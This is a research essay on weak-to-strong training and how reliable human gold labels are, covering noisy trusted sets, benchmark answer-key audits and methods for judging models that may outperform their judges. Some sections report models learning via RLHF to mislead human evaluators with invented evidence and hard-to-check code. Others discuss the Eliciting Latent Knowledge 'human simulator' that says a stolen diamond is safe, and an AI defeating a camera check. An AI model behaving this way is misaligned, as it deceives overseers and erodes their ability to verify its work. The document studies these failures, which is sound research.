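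This does not make a noisy trusted set as good as a clean one. The best weight for a label is again Ivanova and Ablin's ratio of its frequency in the trusted set to its frequency in the weak set. Suppose the true label for a pair favours answer A with probability 0.9, and 30 per cent of the weak labels are flipped, so that 66 per cent of them favour A. With a clean trusted set, labels for A should get 4.6 times the weight of labels for B. If 10 per cent of the trusted labels were flipped, this would fall to 2.3. If 30 per cent were flipped, it would fall to 1, and the weights would correct nothing. Independent selection keeps the choice of pairs from distorting the true preferences, but the theorem still requires true labels in the trusted set.

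Ordinary ways of collecting preferences can break even the selection assumption. Suppose 60 per cent of annotators prefer answer A, and a developer keeps only pairs on which two annotators agree. Both choose A 36 per cent of the time and B 16 per cent, so 69 per cent of the kept labels favour A, rather than 60. Coverage can also fail. The dialogue data that Qu and colleagues used combine helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, and if the trusted set were drawn only from the helpfulness comparisons, the harmlessness ones would have no chance of selection.

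Qu and colleagues avoid the need for trusted labels by using the consistency objective described earlier, which treats the model's own confident preference as the label. They found that labels from a model trained on unflipped data disagreed with the dataset's preferences 17 per cent of the time for summaries and 24 per cent for dialogue. In most settings the method did about as well as one with clean trusted labels, so the signal that sets the weights may tolerate errors at roughly this rate when the weak labels' own errors are random. A model trained on flipped labels would probably make more mistakes, though, and some of the disagreements may be errors in the dataset.

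The "clean" comparison set was small, with 256 pairs for summaries and 512 for dialogue. It may also have contained errors, because Qu and colleagues reversed a label only if three language models all judged it wrong. The clean set clearly beat a fixed weighting rule that used no trusted set in only two of six settings, by 13 points for summaries with 40 per cent of labels flipped and by 9.5 points for dialogue with 30 per cent flipped. In the other four, corrupting the trusted set could have shown little, because even a clean one had little or no advantage over the fixed rule.

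### Choosing a checkpoint also uses trusted labels

A developer who doesn't use trusted labels to weight or filter data may still use them to decide when to stop training. Burns and colleagues found that when the strong model was much larger than its supervisor, the strong model's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. They measured progress by the share of the performance gap recovered. This gap is the difference between the weak supervisor's accuracy and the accuracy the strong model reaches when trained on correct labels.

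On language tasks, stopping at the checkpoint that did best on the correct test labels raised this share by 15 percentage points compared with training to the end, and by 10 compared with using the weak labels to decide when to stop. When the task was predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the gain over training to the end was about 5 points. Burns and colleagues call choosing the checkpoint this way cheating and do not count it as a valid method.

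The 10-point difference is the closest these experiments come to a test of shared errors. Using weak labels to decide when to stop training is equivalent to using a trusted set that repeats all the weak supervisor's mistakes, and it favours checkpoints that imitate those mistakes. But part of the difference may come from chance, because Burns and colleagues used the same correct labels to pick the best checkpoint and to score it. They note that noise may make their best accuracies slightly too high.

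This effect could be large when the trusted set is small. Suppose a developer uses 200 trusted labels to compare 20 checkpoints that all have a true accuracy of 75 per cent. Each measured accuracy has a standard error of 3.1 points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8 because the checkpoints give mostly the same answers, the highest-scoring checkpoint will, on average, appear 2.6 points more accurate than it is. If the performance gap is 20 points, that looks like recovering an extra 13 per cent of it. With 5,000 labels, the overestimate falls to under 3 per cent of the gap.

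Theory supports stopping early, but developers must still decide when. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) proves that a good stopping time exists for a simplified model with plenty of data, but the time depends on properties of the data that a developer may not know. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also concludes that the strong model should not be trained too much on weak labels. Burns and colleagues reduced the dependence on correct labels by adding a loss that reinforces the model's confidence in its own predictions. When the gap between the two models was large, this reduced the advantage of using correct rather than weak labels to decide when to stop from 15 points to about 5.

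Choosing how many weak labels to keep raises the same issue. In their general-knowledge experiments, Uzunoğlu and colleagues used correct target labels to count how many of the supervisor's answers were right, then kept that many weak labels, up to 2,000. The comparison is fair because every method kept the same number, but a developer without target labels would have to estimate that number.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues also propose using a small labelled sample from the target task to choose a score threshold. In their chess test, they used 3,000 puzzles and wanted at most 10 per cent of the kept labels to be wrong. About 474 puzzles passed the chosen threshold. With that many puzzles, the margin added to the observed error rate to allow for chance, at 90 per cent confidence, is 4.9 percentage points if the threshold was fixed in advance. Allowing for a search over 3,000 possible thresholds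 raises the margin to 10.4 points, which exceeds the 10 per cent limit even if no errors are observed. They acknowledge that no threshold passes this stricter test and report the version that doesn't correct for the search. The error rate on separate data stayed below 10 per cent, but this was not formally guaranteed.

### The missing experiment

A direct test would keep the weak labels fixed and change only the trusted set. Maths problems would suit this test because a program can check the answers without relying on the trusted labels. Researchers could take problems from 20 topics, use a small language model as the weak supervisor and train a larger model on the small model's answers. They should first confirm that a clean trusted set clearly helps.

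Researchers could then compare trusted sets of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 problems, with 0, 5, 10, 20 and 40 per cent of the labels wrong. They would create the errors in five ways at each error rate above zero.

| Kind of error | How to create it |
|---|---|
| Scattered | Replace randomly chosen labels with random wrong answers |
| Concentrated | Put the errors in as few topics as possible |
| Shared with the weak supervisor | Use the supervisor's own wrong answers as labels |
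| Shared with the strong model | Use wrong answers that the strong model gave before training |
| Adversarial | Change the labels with the largest estimated effect on one topic |

This gives 63 combinations, or 315 trusted sets if the researchers draw five for each combination. Fitting a trust predictor to every set would take little compute, because the predictors are small and reuse stored activations. Training a strong model for every set would take much more, so the researchers could train strong models for about 20 combinations, including all five kinds of error at the same size and rate. They should test at least one reweighting method alongside the predictors, because the two use trusted labels very differently. Backdoors would need a separate test with triggers in the inputs.

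The comparison should include methods that use no trusted labels and a simpler method that does. Burns and colleagues trained a strong model on weak labels, then fitted a linear classifier to its internal activations using correct labels. The classifier averaged 78 per cent accuracy on a group of language tasks, compared with 72 per cent without the weak-label training and 82 per cent for full training on correct labels. A developer has little reason to use a correction method that does worse than such a classifier with the same flawed trusted set.

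For each strong model, the researchers should record true accuracy by topic, the share of each topic's wrong weak labels that were kept or given high weight, and how often the model repeats the errors they inserted. They should measure these at the end of training and at the checkpoint a developer would choose using held-out labels with the same errors. With 500 test problems per topic, the standard error of each topic's accuracy would be at most 2.2 percentage points, small enough to detect a topic on which the correction has reversed. The researchers should also score each model on the flawed held-out labels to measure how far the accuracy a developer sees differs from the true accuracy.

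## How reliable are human gold labels on the hardest tasks?

The experiment proposed above uses maths problems because a program can check the answers. On most hard tasks, the trusted labels come from experts. Audits of benchmarks give some idea of how often those experts are wrong, because developers make a benchmark's answer key much as they make a trusted set. Experts write questions with answers, and other experts review them. Some benchmarks are also used as trusted sets, like MMLU and ARC in the experiments on language models.

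### What the audits found

The research organisation Epoch AI made FrontierMath, a set of unpublished maths problems that can take a specialist hours or days. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives the result of a review completed in June 2026. In SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, a model must change real software, and the answer key for each task is a set of tests that the changed program must pass. OpenAI audited these benchmarks in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) and, some months later, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

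*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) introduced 2,500 questions written by experts in dozens of subjects. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) describes how FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, audited part of the exam. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) rechecked the whole exam in *HLE-Verified*.

| Answer key | Sample | Auditors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
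| FrontierMath | All 350 problems | Epoch AI, using AI and then human reviewers | Errors in 147 (42%): 135 corrected, 12 removed |
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500 tasks, all of which OpenAI's o3 model often failed | OpenAI, with at least six engineers per task | Serious faults in 59.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 public tasks, 286 of them flagged for close review | OpenAI, using AI agents and a researcher, and separately five engineers per task | 200 broken (27.4%) according to the agents and researcher, 249 (34.1%) according to the engineers |
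| Humanity's Last Exam, chemistry and biology | 321 text-only questions | FutureHouse, using an AI agent and outside experts | Published research contradicts about 30% of answers; about 20% depend on interpretation |
| Humanity's Last Exam, all subjects | 2,500 questions | Alibaba researchers, outside experts and AI models | 668 sound, 1,143 revised, 689 unsettled |

These percentages are not comparable, because the 59.4 per cent for SWE-bench Verified applies only to tasks that a good model often failed. That is 82 tasks, or 16 per cent of the full 500, and the true share is higher if any of the 362 tasks outside that group are flawed. OpenAI's estimate that about 30 per cent of SWE-bench Pro is broken could also be too low, because the engineers saw only the tasks that an automatic filter had flagged.

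The 73 per cent of the exam that Zhai and colleagues revised or left unsettled is not necessarily all wrong. The revised questions seem to include some where only the written explanation was faulty, and the unsettled ones include questions from subjects that the auditors did not try to repair. Their model scores give a better estimate. Accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points on text-only questions whose wording or answer had changed, and by 8 to 12 points over all text-only questions. For five of the seven models compared, the overall rise is 26 per cent of the rise on changed questions. If scores on the unchanged questions stayed the same, they must have changed the wording or answer of about a quarter of the text-only questions, though some of those changes only repaired notation.

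The error rate also depends on how many experts have to object. A later version of *Humanity's Last Exam* reports a check of biology, chemistry and health questions that the exam's creators ran after FutureHouse's audit. Experts disagreed with about 18 per cent of the answers, or 25 per cent if one dissenting expert is enough to flag a question.

Early reviews can miss most of the errors. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) reported in *FrontierMath*, Epoch AI's announcement of the benchmark, that experts had reviewed every problem and that second reviews of a random sample found errors in about one in 20. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and the final count was 42 per cent. Epoch AI had added many problems in the meantime, and the final count may include less serious errors,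 but this seems unlikely to explain an eightfold rise.

### Why errors collect in the hardest questions

Humanity's Last Exam was designed to contain questions that current models would fail. A model can fail because the question is hard or because the answer key is wrong, so choosing questions this way also selects for wrong keys.

Suppose 5 per cent of the submitted questions have a wrong answer key, and a model never happens to match one. If the model answers half of the sound questions correctly and the designers keep only the questions it appears to fail, 10 per cent of the kept questions have a wrong key. If it answers 90 per cent of the sound questions correctly, the share is 34 per cent, and at 98 per cent it is 72 per cent. As models improve, wrong keys therefore account for more of their apparent failures. The same selection explains the high share of flawed tasks in OpenAI's sample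 of tasks that o3 often failed.

Careful review could remove the wrong answer keys, but according to the news site The Decoder, the exam's reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy. Because correction looks most useful where the current model seems to be wrong, a developer might fill a trusted set with those cases and run the same risk of collecting wrong labels.

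### Which errors does more checking remove?

Gold labels can be wrong for at least four reasons: slips, ambiguous questions, faulty checking procedures and blind spots that the experts share. Extra labels reliably remove only slips.

A slip is an isolated mistake that its author would recognise when shown it. In one physics question from Humanity's Last Exam, for example, the author confused several kinds of energy and gave a negative value to a quantity that has to be positive. If three people answer independently and each is wrong 10 per cent of the time, the majority answer is wrong at most 2.8 per cent of the time. In the five subjects where Zhai and colleagues revised questions, plainly incorrect answers made up about 70 to 97 per cent of the faults in the answer field. Not all of these were slips, since a plainly incorrect answer can also come from a misunderstanding that other experts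 share.

An ambiguous question has more than one defensible answer. More labels show how opinion divides, but someone still has to rewrite the question. The quality of the wording varies a lot by subject. Among the questions that failed Zhai and colleagues' first check, the wording was clearly sound in over 92 per cent of cases in both maths and biology and medicine, but in only 30 per cent in physics. The share was lower still in engineering and the humanities. Where the share was low, the auditors mostly recorded the wording as uncertain, not as wrong.

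A faulty checking procedure rejects right answers or accepts wrong ones, even when the experts understand the task well. In 35.5 per cent of the SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI audited, the tests required details that the task description left open. One set of tests imported a function named `get_annotation`, but the description never mentioned that name, so a program that solved the problem under another name failed. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for features that were not in the description. In January 2026, Epoch AI found that its grading program had marked correct answers to one problem as wrong, according to the changelog in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. Fixing the program gave five models or model settings credit for answers they had already submitted. More human labels would not have helped, because the fault was in the program.

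Tests can also accept incomplete solutions, and this error is harder to notice because people rarely investigate a pass. OpenAI's engineers judged that tests covering too little of the requested feature were the main fault in 9.4 per cent of SWE-bench Pro tasks, while the AI agents put the figure at 4.1 per cent. The best model passed 80.3 per cent of the public tasks. If 30 per cent are broken, sound tasks can account for at most 70 points of that score, so the model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Weak tests may explain some of these passes. Others may come from models that guessed or remembered the unstated details, as OpenAI found when GPT-5.2 solved 31 nearly impossible tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

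A shared blind spot is a systematic error common to the people who write and check the labels, so more labels from the same kind of expert do not remove it. An extra reviewer may add little, as SWE-bench Verified shows. In 2024, OpenAI had three engineers independently review each of 1,699 tasks to remove faulty ones, but a later audit found that at least 82 of the 500 tasks in the resulting set were still flawed. The audit used more reviewers, but it also used repeated attempts by a capable model to identify suspicious tasks.

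Such audits bring in new evidence, but they mainly expose errors where the model and the answer key disagree. If a model has learned the same mistake as the experts, its answer matches the key and the question looks sound. The audits therefore provide little evidence of how often models and experts make the same mistakes.

In adjudication, a senior expert reads the arguments on each side of a disagreement and settles it, which can correct a mistake that a majority vote would keep. Zhai and colleagues had two expert teams propose repairs independently and a third group make the final decision. This process settled the 1,143 revised questions. The 689 unsettled questions include some where the experts still disagreed, where the answer depended on unusual assumptions, or where nobody involved had the necessary knowledge.

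It is harder to tell whether the adjudicated answers are right. Zhai and colleagues point out that models scored higher on the revised questions, with GPT-5.2 rising from 14 to 52 per cent, and that the models' confidence matched their accuracy better. But models had helped to flag the suspicious answers and suggested some of the repairs, so scores would also rise if an expert wrongly accepted a model's answer. A better test would be to have an independent panel answer a sample of the revised questions without seeing the models' answers.

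### Answers that persuade the people who check them

Experts often make gold labels by judging a model's answer instead of writing their own, so the reliability of these labels depends on the model as well as the judge. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how that reliability changes when a model is trained on human approval. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards a model for answers that people rate highly, usually through a second model that imitates their ratings.

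In the reading task, a small language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes for each question. In the programming task, another small model wrote Python programs, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each one and could run their own tests. Wen and colleagues compared these verdicts with more reliable labels, which came from several people working without a time limit for the reading questions and from an average of 34 tests per program for the programming task.

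| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted, before and after RLHF (%) | Wrong verdicts overall, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, from human judgements of similar arguments | 41.0, then 65.1 | 42.9, then 58.5 |
| Reading, from general chatbot preferences | 46.7, then 70.2 | 40.8, then 48.2 |
| Programming, from passing the two simplest tests | 29.6, then 47.9 | 31.3, then 45.7 |

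Evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the answers after training, although the models were hardly any more accurate. In the first row, evaluators chose wrongly between two answers 58.5 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing. They had also become less willing to accept right answers. If the model's accuracy had stayed the same, about 11 of the 16 extra points of error would come from accepting wrong answers and 5 from rejecting right ones.

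The evaluators used the full three minutes on reading questions both before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on the programs after it, so they were not simply less careful. Yet between 71 and 90 per cent of them made more errors after the training, depending on the task and reward. After RLHF, the reading model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators thought of. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead, the models' accuracy rose and their mistakes misled people far less often. The problem therefore seems to have come from the flawed reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

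The experiments used models with 7 billion parameters, which are weak by current standards, and the evaluators had limited time. People without a time limit had supplied the correct labels for the same reading questions, so more time would probably have prevented many of the errors. More time would not help on tasks where even the best experts can never find the mistake. The programming reward was only a stand-in for human approval, although it correlated with the evaluators' verdicts (0.59) almost as well as those verdicts correlated with one another (0.63).

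A developer therefore can't measure an annotator's error rate once and assume it will stay the same. A persuasive argument also affects many evaluators in the same way, so a majority vote does not remove their mistakes.

### Judging a model that may be better than its judges

A superhuman task is one on which a model can be right where the best available human judges are wrong. If the human labels count as the truth, each such correct answer is scored as an error. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) shows how to compare people and models when nobody has the true labels.

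They first find the highest accuracy that the people could have. Let $\ell_i$ and $\ell_j$ be the labels from two annotators, and $\ell_\star$ the unknown true label. Two people who are both right must agree, so they agree at least as often as they are both right. Xu and colleagues assume that one annotator is at least as likely to be right when another is right. Then

$$P(\ell_i=\ell_j)\;\ge\;P(\ell_i=\ell_\star \text{ and } \ell_j=\ell_\star)\;\ge\;P(\ell_i=\ell_\star)\,P(\ell_j=\ell_\star).$$

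Averaging over all pairs of the $K$ annotators gives

$$\text{average human accuracy}\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{i=1}^K\sum_{j=1}^K P(\ell_i=\ell_j)}.$$

If people agree 81 per cent of the time, their average accuracy is at most about 90 per cent. The calculation also pairs each annotator with themselves, which makes the limit too high when there are few annotators. With three, it rises to 93 per cent. Xu and colleagues also use a tighter limit that leaves out these pairs, but this is approximate and can be slightly too low if some annotators are better than others.

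This limit still holds when experts share errors, but it becomes less informative. If everyone gives the same wrong answers, agreement is 100 per cent and the limit rules nothing out. The limit can fail when experts specialise. Suppose one expert is right on 90 per cent of physics questions and 50 per cent of chemistry questions, and another has the opposite strengths. If the test has equal numbers of each, and the experts' mistakes are independent within each subject and never produce the same wrong answer, they agree 45 per cent of the time. The tighter version then gives a limit of 67 per cent, although each expert is right on 70 per cent of the questions.

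For the model, Xu and colleagues need a minimum accuracy. They pool the human labels, for example by majority vote, and measure how often the model agrees with the result. Agreement and accuracy break down as follows:

- Agreement with the pooled label = both right + both wrong with the same label.
- Accuracy of the model = both right + model right where the pooled label is wrong.

The model's agreement with the pooled human label is a lower bound on its accuracy if, when the pooled label is wrong, the model is right at least as often as it repeats the mistake. If this lower bound is higher than the upper bound on the annotators' average accuracy, the model is more accurate than the average annotator.

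The condition fails when the model shares the annotators' errors. Suppose there are two possible labels and a fifth of the inputs are hard. Many annotators label the inputs, and each is right on 95 per cent of the easy ones and 40 per cent of the hard ones, with independent errors within each group. The majority label is then almost always wrong on the hard inputs. A model that has learned to reproduce the majority label agrees with it nearly 100 per cent of the time. Any two annotators agree 83 per cent of the time, so their average accuracy appears to be at most 91 per cent. The method would therefore rate the model as superhuman by about nine points, even though the model's true accuracy is 80 per cent and the average annotator's is 84.

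Xu and colleagues applied their method to SNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A language model called SemBERT agreed with the majority label 91.9 per cent of the time, while the method's tighter upper limit on average human accuracy was 87.9 per cent. Xu and colleagues report 99.99 per cent confidence that the model was better than the average annotator. For the best model at judging whether film reviews were positive or negative, the confidence was only 62 per cent, because the test set was smaller and the margin narrower. These confidence figures account for chance in the choice of test examples, but not for the possibility that the method's assumptions are wrong. The models had also learned from human labels, so they could have acquired human errors.

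Xu and colleagues tested the assumptions by asking ten people to name the most common colour or shape in each of 100 computer-generated pictures, where the true answer was known. When the pooled human label for shapes was wrong, a well-trained model was right 89.5 per cent of the time and a weaker one 57.9 per cent. Both models passed the test, but the percentages are consistent with 17 and 11 correct answers out of only 19. More importantly, the models had learned from the generated pictures rather than from people's answers, so they had little opportunity to pick up human mistakes.

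The paper recommends collecting a small set of true labels to check the assumptions on each new task. This check depends on inputs where the pooled human label is wrong, which may be rare. If it is wrong on 5 per cent of inputs, 200 true labels provide about ten such cases. With two possible labels, a model that guessed on those ten inputs would get at least six right 38 per cent of the time. On a superhuman task, "true" labels from the same experts would contain the same systematic errors.

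In mathematics, a computer can sometimes verify a proof that no human has read. Epoch AI has assembled 68 problems stated in Lean, a programming language that allows this. Someone still has to make sure that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended, because a valid proof of the wrong statement also passes. AI wrote 18 of the 68 statements. These 18 passed Epoch AI's initial review, but its staff are not Lean experts and warn that errors may remain.

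## What follows for correction when the human labels are wrong and the model may be right?

Suppose people answer yes-or-no questions correctly 85 per cent of the time and a model does so 95 per cent of the time, with independent errors. They disagree when exactly one is wrong. Only the model is right on 14.25 per cent of questions (0.95 × 0.15), and only the people are right on 4.25 per cent (0.85 × 0.05). So they disagree on 18.5 per cent of questions, and the model is right in 77 per cent of those cases. A developer who always uses the human label when the two disagree removes 4.25 points of error and adds 14.25, so accuracy falls from 95 to 85 per cent.

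Scoring against the human labels hides this loss. A perfect labeller scores 85 per cent, the model scores 81.5, and a program that copies every human error scores 100. The scores can still rank models correctly if their errors are independent of human errors, because each extra point of true accuracy adds 0.7 points to the score. The ranking fails once a model shares human errors. A model that is right 88 per cent of the time scores 93 per cent if five in six of its errors are ones people also make.

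The example's least realistic assumption is that the model's errors are independent of people's, since models learn from human text and labels. The table keeps both accuracies fixed and varies how many of the model's errors people also make.

| Share of the model's errors that people also make | Disagreements (% of questions) | Model right when they disagree (%) | Both wrong when they agree (%) | Model's score against human labels (%) |
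|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% (independent) | 18.5 | 77 | 0.9 | 81.5 |
| 50% | 15.0 | 83 | 2.9 | 85.0 |
| 100% | 10.0 | 100 | 5.6 | 90.0 |

Siding with people when they disagree with the model lowers accuracy by ten points in every row. But as people share more of the model's errors, disagreement becomes stronger evidence that the model is right, and agreement becomes weaker evidence that both are. In the last row, the human labels can't correct any of the model's mistakes.

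The averages can also hide topics on which people are more accurate than the model. Suppose that on a tenth of the questions people are right 99 per cent of the time and the model only 70 per cent. Using the human labels only on that topic would raise the model's overall accuracy from 95 to 97.9 per cent. But the developer has to know which topic it is, and can't learn that from labels by the same people.

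The same human labels might still have helped earlier in training, when they were more accurate than the weak labels. They start to limit the model once it is more accurate than they are.

### What a trusted set of human judgements rewards

A model can learn the right answers despite the judges' random errors, because the right answer is still the most common label. But if all the judges are wrong on the same recognisable 15 per cent of questions, the model that best predicts their labels repeats their mistakes, so its accuracy is only 85 per cent.

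Reweighting doesn't prevent this, because it only lowers the loss on the trusted labels. A developer may intend those labels to record whether an argument is valid, but training rewards the model for predicting whether these judges would accept it. The two differ only where the judges are wrong, and the trusted labels don't help in those cases.

### The human simulator

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain in *Eliciting latent knowledge* how a model could learn to answer the second question even if every training label is correct. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond by operating machinery too complicated for people to follow. One part, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show after a series of actions, and people approve the actions whose forecast looks good. Some actions would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. A predictor that forecasts the resulting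 video correctly must represent the tampering somewhere in its calculations, even though the video looks normal.

The developer therefore adds a second output, the reporter, which answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" from the predictor's internal state. People can label only situations they understand, so the developer trains the reporter on those and hopes it will be honest about the rest.

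At least two reporters fit such data perfectly. A direct translator finds what the predictor represents about the diamond and puts it into human terms. A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and gives that as its answer. The two agree wherever people can tell what happened, but when a theft leaves no visible trace, the translator reports that the diamond is gone and the simulator reports that it is safe.

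Human mistakes break the tie in favour of the simulator, because it reproduces them and the translator doesn't. If the translator gives the true answer a probability of 0.99, each wrong label adds about 6.6 bits to its cross-entropy loss, but almost nothing to the loss of a simulator that predicts the mistake. If 1 per cent of labels are wrong in a predictable way, the simulator has an advantage of about 660 bits over 10,000 labels and 66,000 bits over a million. If training favours simpler models, the translator has to be simpler by more than this margin to win, so collecting more labels of the same quality makes it less likely to win. Random slips don't add to the simulator's advantage, because it can't predict them either.

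Christiano and colleagues estimate that if training an honest reporter takes 10,000 examples, developers can tolerate only an error rate well below one in 10,000. They also suggest finding the few examples that tip training towards the simulator, then discarding them or relabelling them more carefully.

They consider three ways to get better labels and find a counterexample to each. In the first, the person who planned the tampering also labels the scene, since they know things an observer would miss. A reporter could match these labels by simulating a very thorough human observer. In the second, AI assistants teach the judges more about the world. But training a network may produce knowledge with less computation than any process that explains things to people, so for the same computing budget the predictor could still contain information the judges lack. The third searches for the change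 to a person's picture of the world that would let them predict the video best. But the resulting picture might describe only particles and contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond.

Changing the training reward has run into similar trouble. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes proposals to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. A dishonest reporter could earn this reward by using that state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the many stories that a person would find consistent with the video.

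These counterexamples show only that a method could fail. Christiano and colleagues reject a training method if they can describe any plausible case in which it fails, and they find it plausible at first sight that honesty on easy questions would carry over to hard ones. The argument gives no estimate of how often training would produce a simulator. But language models already learn to predict what people write, so a simulator could probably reuse that ability.

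### The case for human labels

Random human errors average out. If each person is right 85 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority of three people is right 94 per cent of the time. The majority of five is right 97 per cent of the time, which is better than the model's 95 per cent. Voting doesn't remove errors that everyone shares, however. If everyone gets the same 10 per cent of questions wrong, the majority can't be right more than 90 per cent of the time, however many people vote.

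A strong model can also generalise past its supervisor's systematic errors, at least partly. Lang and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on labels from GPT-2, a far smaller model from 2019.

| Training for the strong model | SciQ (%) | BoolQ (%) | CosmosQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the weak supervisor's own accuracy) | 64.7 | 64.9 | 67.2 |
| Weak labels | 77.9 | 65.9 | 72.0 |
| Weak labels, with a loss that reinforces the model's own confidence | 82.2 | 62.2 | 73.4 |
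| Correct labels | 93.4 | 89.9 | 89.7 |

The strong model beat its supervisor on all three tasks, but on BoolQ by only one point out of a possible 25. Reinforcing its confidence helped on the other two tasks but made it less accurate than its supervisor on BoolQ, so encouraging a model to overrule its labels is not always safe. These results may also overstate how well a model would do on superhuman tasks. A strong model can overrule GPT-2 on school science because it has read many correct explanations written by people. Where people are wrong, the text they write is likely to contain the same error.

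Theory gives no general answer. Some mathematical models of weak-to-strong training guarantee success, but Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, analyse one in which training on weak labels fails. They assume that a pretrained model can answer in several modes, and that the new task needs a different mixture of modes from the one it learned. Training on weak labels then leaves an error that no amount of data removes. The same is true of label refinement, in which the strong model uses weakly labelled examples to write new labels. It has to infer the right mode from those examples, and if it gets the mode wrong a tenth of the time, a tenth of the new labels come from the wrong mode, however many questions it labels. Somerstep and colleagues show that a third procedure could recover the right mixture, but warn that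 it may not be practical for real tasks.

When the question is what people want, it makes no sense to say that the model is right and the person wrong, unless the person has made a slip or would change their mind with more information. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, built a set of poem comparisons in which the better poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. Their method, which trains a model without human labels, did no better than guessing, because nothing in the model could reveal this preference. Many practical questions depend on both facts and preferences. Whether a program is helpful depends partly on whether it works, which a model may judge better than a person, and partly on what the user wanted.

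### Trusting people only on questions they can settle

One alternative is to use human gold labels only for easy questions and rely on the model to generalise to harder ones. In some question-answering tests, models trained on easy questions did about as well on hard questions as models trained on hard ones. Hard questions also cost more to label, and their labels contain more errors. But Kordi et al. (2026) found that generalisation across difficulty levels is often limited. They rated the difficulty of questions in six datasets by which of thousands of language models answered them correctly, rather than by human opinion. Training on only easy or only hard questions did not consistently improve results across the full range of difficulty.

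Both kinds of evidence come from questions whose answers people know, so they test difficulty, not whether a model stays honest where people can't check it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) states the assumptions behind this kind of training. Success on the training task must reliably indicate success on the real task, this link must hold after deployment, and the model's ability must carry over. A human simulator meets the third condition but fails the second, because it still predicts human answers very well when they are no longer correct.

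### Waiting for the outcome, or for a proof

Some labels can be checked against events or a formal proof. A developer with a limited number of checks would naturally use them on disagreements between the model and the human labels. In the central example, 1,000 questions produce 185 disagreements. If checks settle all of them and the developer corrects the model accordingly, its accuracy rises from 95 to 99.25 per cent. Checking just 50 disagreements at random would probably be enough to show that the model is usually right when it disagrees with the labels, since the standard error would be about 6 percentage points.

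This approach misses errors that people and the model share. If people make all of the model's mistakes too, they disagree with the model on 100 of the 1,000 questions. The model is right on all 100, so its accuracy stays at 95 per cent. To find the remaining errors, the developer has to check questions on which the model and the people agree. Random checks of those questions find about one error in every 18 if people share all of the model's mistakes, and about one in every 109 if errors are independent.

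Wen and colleagues describe one standard way to go beyond human supervision, which is to use rewards that a program can verify, such as whether an answer in mathematics matches a known one. They point out that most tasks have no such reward. Outcomes can also arrive too late, or only for some decisions. A bank learns whether an applicant repays a loan only if it grants the loan, so outcomes can't correct its errors on the applicants it rejects.

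Checking a proof still requires trusting the formal statement, and checking an outcome still requires trusting the measurement. In the diamond example, the outcome check is the camera, which the AI can defeat.

### Giving judges more help

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* describes several ways to improve human judgement. Developers can choose and train judges more carefully, or build tools that make review easier. They can also split a hard task into parts that people can check, then combine the verdicts. In debate, two models argue opposite sides before a judge, in the hope that a true claim is easier to defend than a false one.

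*Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that teams of people and models have answered questions better than either people or models alone, but that in other research the benefit of AI assistance depended heavily on the task.

Judges can also become more accurate without getting any better at telling good arguments from bad. Suppose the judges in the central example see the model's argument and change their minds in 60 per cent of disagreements, whether or not the model is right. Their accuracy rises from 85 to 91 per cent, but the trusted labels become much worse at exposing the model's errors. On the questions that the model gets wrong, the share the judges answer correctly falls from 85 to 34 per cent.

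To beat the model working alone, the judges must be able to tell its right arguments from its wrong ones. If its wrong arguments mislead them in 10 per cent of the cases where they had been right, its right arguments must convince them in more than 73 per cent of the cases where they had been wrong. A fair test of assisted judging would therefore compare the assisted judges with the model alone, and report separately how many of the model's mistakes the judges catch. The developer would have to repeat the test for each new model, because training on human approval can make wrong answers more persuasive.

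Assisted judging assumes that the assistance favours the truth and that the judges can follow it. Christiano and colleagues grant the first assumption for the sake of argument but object to the second, because a predictor may contain information that no practical explanation would convey to a person.

### Checking answers against one another

We can detect errors without any labels when answers contradict one another. Two solutions to a maths problem can't both be right if they end in different numbers, and answer A can't be better than answer B if B is better than A.

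In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested how much such rules achieve alone. They asked a pretrained model to judge several solutions to each problem in GSM8K. They marked the solution that the model scored highest as right, along with any others that reached the same final answer, and the rest as wrong. Fine-tuning the model on these labels worked almost as well as fine-tuning it on correct labels. The same was true of Alpaca, a set of paired answers that people have ranked by helpfulness and harmlessness.

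It did not match correct labels on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, even though the consistency rule there used some information from the answer key. The rule, from the original experiments by Wen and colleagues, treats two answers to the same question as consistent if they have the same label and are both true or both false in the answer key. If the model confidently labels one answer false, the rule can supply the correct labels for other answers to that question that the model could not judge by itself.

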